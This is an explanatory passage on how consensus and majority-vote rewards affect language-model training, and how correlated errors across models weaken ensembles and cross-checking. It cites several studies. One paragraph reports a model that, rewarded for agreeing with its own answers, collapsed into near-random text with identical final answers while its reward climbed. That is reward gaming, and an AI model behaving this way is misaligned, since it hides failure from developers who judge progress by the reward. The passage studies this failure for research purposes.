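The classic argument for consensus requires independent errors. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, if answers are independent and each is right with a probability above one half, the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Below one half, adding votes can make the result less accurate. If there are two possible answers and each of three voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one can still win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among the others.

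Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so the effect of rewarding agreement among them depends on whether the model's most common answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a feedback loop in which a wrong majority answer is rewarded, becomes more likely and wins the next vote by a larger margin. Wrong majorities were much more common on difficult questions.

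This makes it surprising that consensus training can correct answers the majority got wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain that each training step adds up the changes suggested by a batch of questions and applies the total to the same parameters. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Errors therefore matter only if they push the model in a similar direction. The sum of 256 wrong labels is 256 times the size of one push if they all push the same way, but only about 16 times (the square root of 256) if their directions are unrelated.

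To test this, the researchers compared the update from each reward with the update from true answers. They also corrupted the true rewards, either at random or by flipping the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses. The table gives the estimated cosine between the two updates for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Wrong rewards (%) | Cosine with the correct update |
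|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.997 |
| Random errors | 20.4 | 1.011 |
| Errors that depend on length | 20.4 | 0.287 |
| Errors that depend on length | 31.4 | −0.129 |

When the same share of rewards was wrong, random errors left the direction of training intact, but systematic errors ruined it. Cumulative similarity would probably produce systematic errors, because it gives higher scores to echoing whatever the topic. A larger and more varied set of conversations would not cancel that bias. Wilson and colleagues expect consensus to fail for the same reason when models share a widespread misconception.

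Even for mathematics, training with majority labels improved accuracy less than training with true labels. After 20 training steps, the majority accuracy of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on new problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true ones.

Longer training can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Qwen mathematics model for matching the majority of its own 32 answers to each problem. On the hardest of three training sets, its accuracy on new problems at first rose about as fast as when it was rewarded for matching the true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Such outputs earn a high reward because the reward depends on whether the answers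 are consistent, not on whether they relate to the question.

The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, so a developer watching only the reward would have mistaken the failure for progress. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when accuracy on them peaks. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a model to use other agents' answers in debate, but avoids the problem by rewarding it only for answers that a program can verify as correct.

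### Partners with the same blind spots

Choosing a team by its score is another form of optimisation, even though it leaves the models unchanged. As with picking the best of N replies, the more pairs a buyer compares, the more the winner will tend to have the traits common among top scorers, and a pool of a hundred models has 4,950 pairs. For cumulative similarity, one of those traits is probably shared training, since Furuya and Kitagawa's method grouped several related models together. Such teams may also share more errors, a further inference that measurements of errors make plausible.

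*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, among 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Across the 71 models, coming from the same company added only about two percentage points to a pair's rate of agreement. Avoiding closely related models may therefore help less than a buyer would hope, and models' names are a poor guide to which ones are related.

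*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often chose another. Including weaker models also lowers a majority's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap between the vote and the best model.

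A similar team can still be the better choice if its members know more, as Furuya and Kitagawa's medical specialists probably did. Three models that are each right 80% of the time but always make the same errors beat the three independent models in the earlier example, whose vote was right 78.4% of the time. The risk is greatest when all the candidates are about equally competent, because differences in similarity then reflect little difference in competence.

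Shared errors also make partners worse at checking each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers as the key for marking others. This method overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the key, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company.

A training experiment suggests that a model can learn more from different partners than from its own answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared three rewards for the same model. Training on its own majority answers raised its score on a mathematics test by 1.5 points, training on the consensus of other models raised it by 4.5, and training on true answers raised it by 5.5. Each figure comes from a single run. A developer who chose similar partners and trained them on their consensus could lose much of that advantage, because training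 would reward any mistake that most of them shared.
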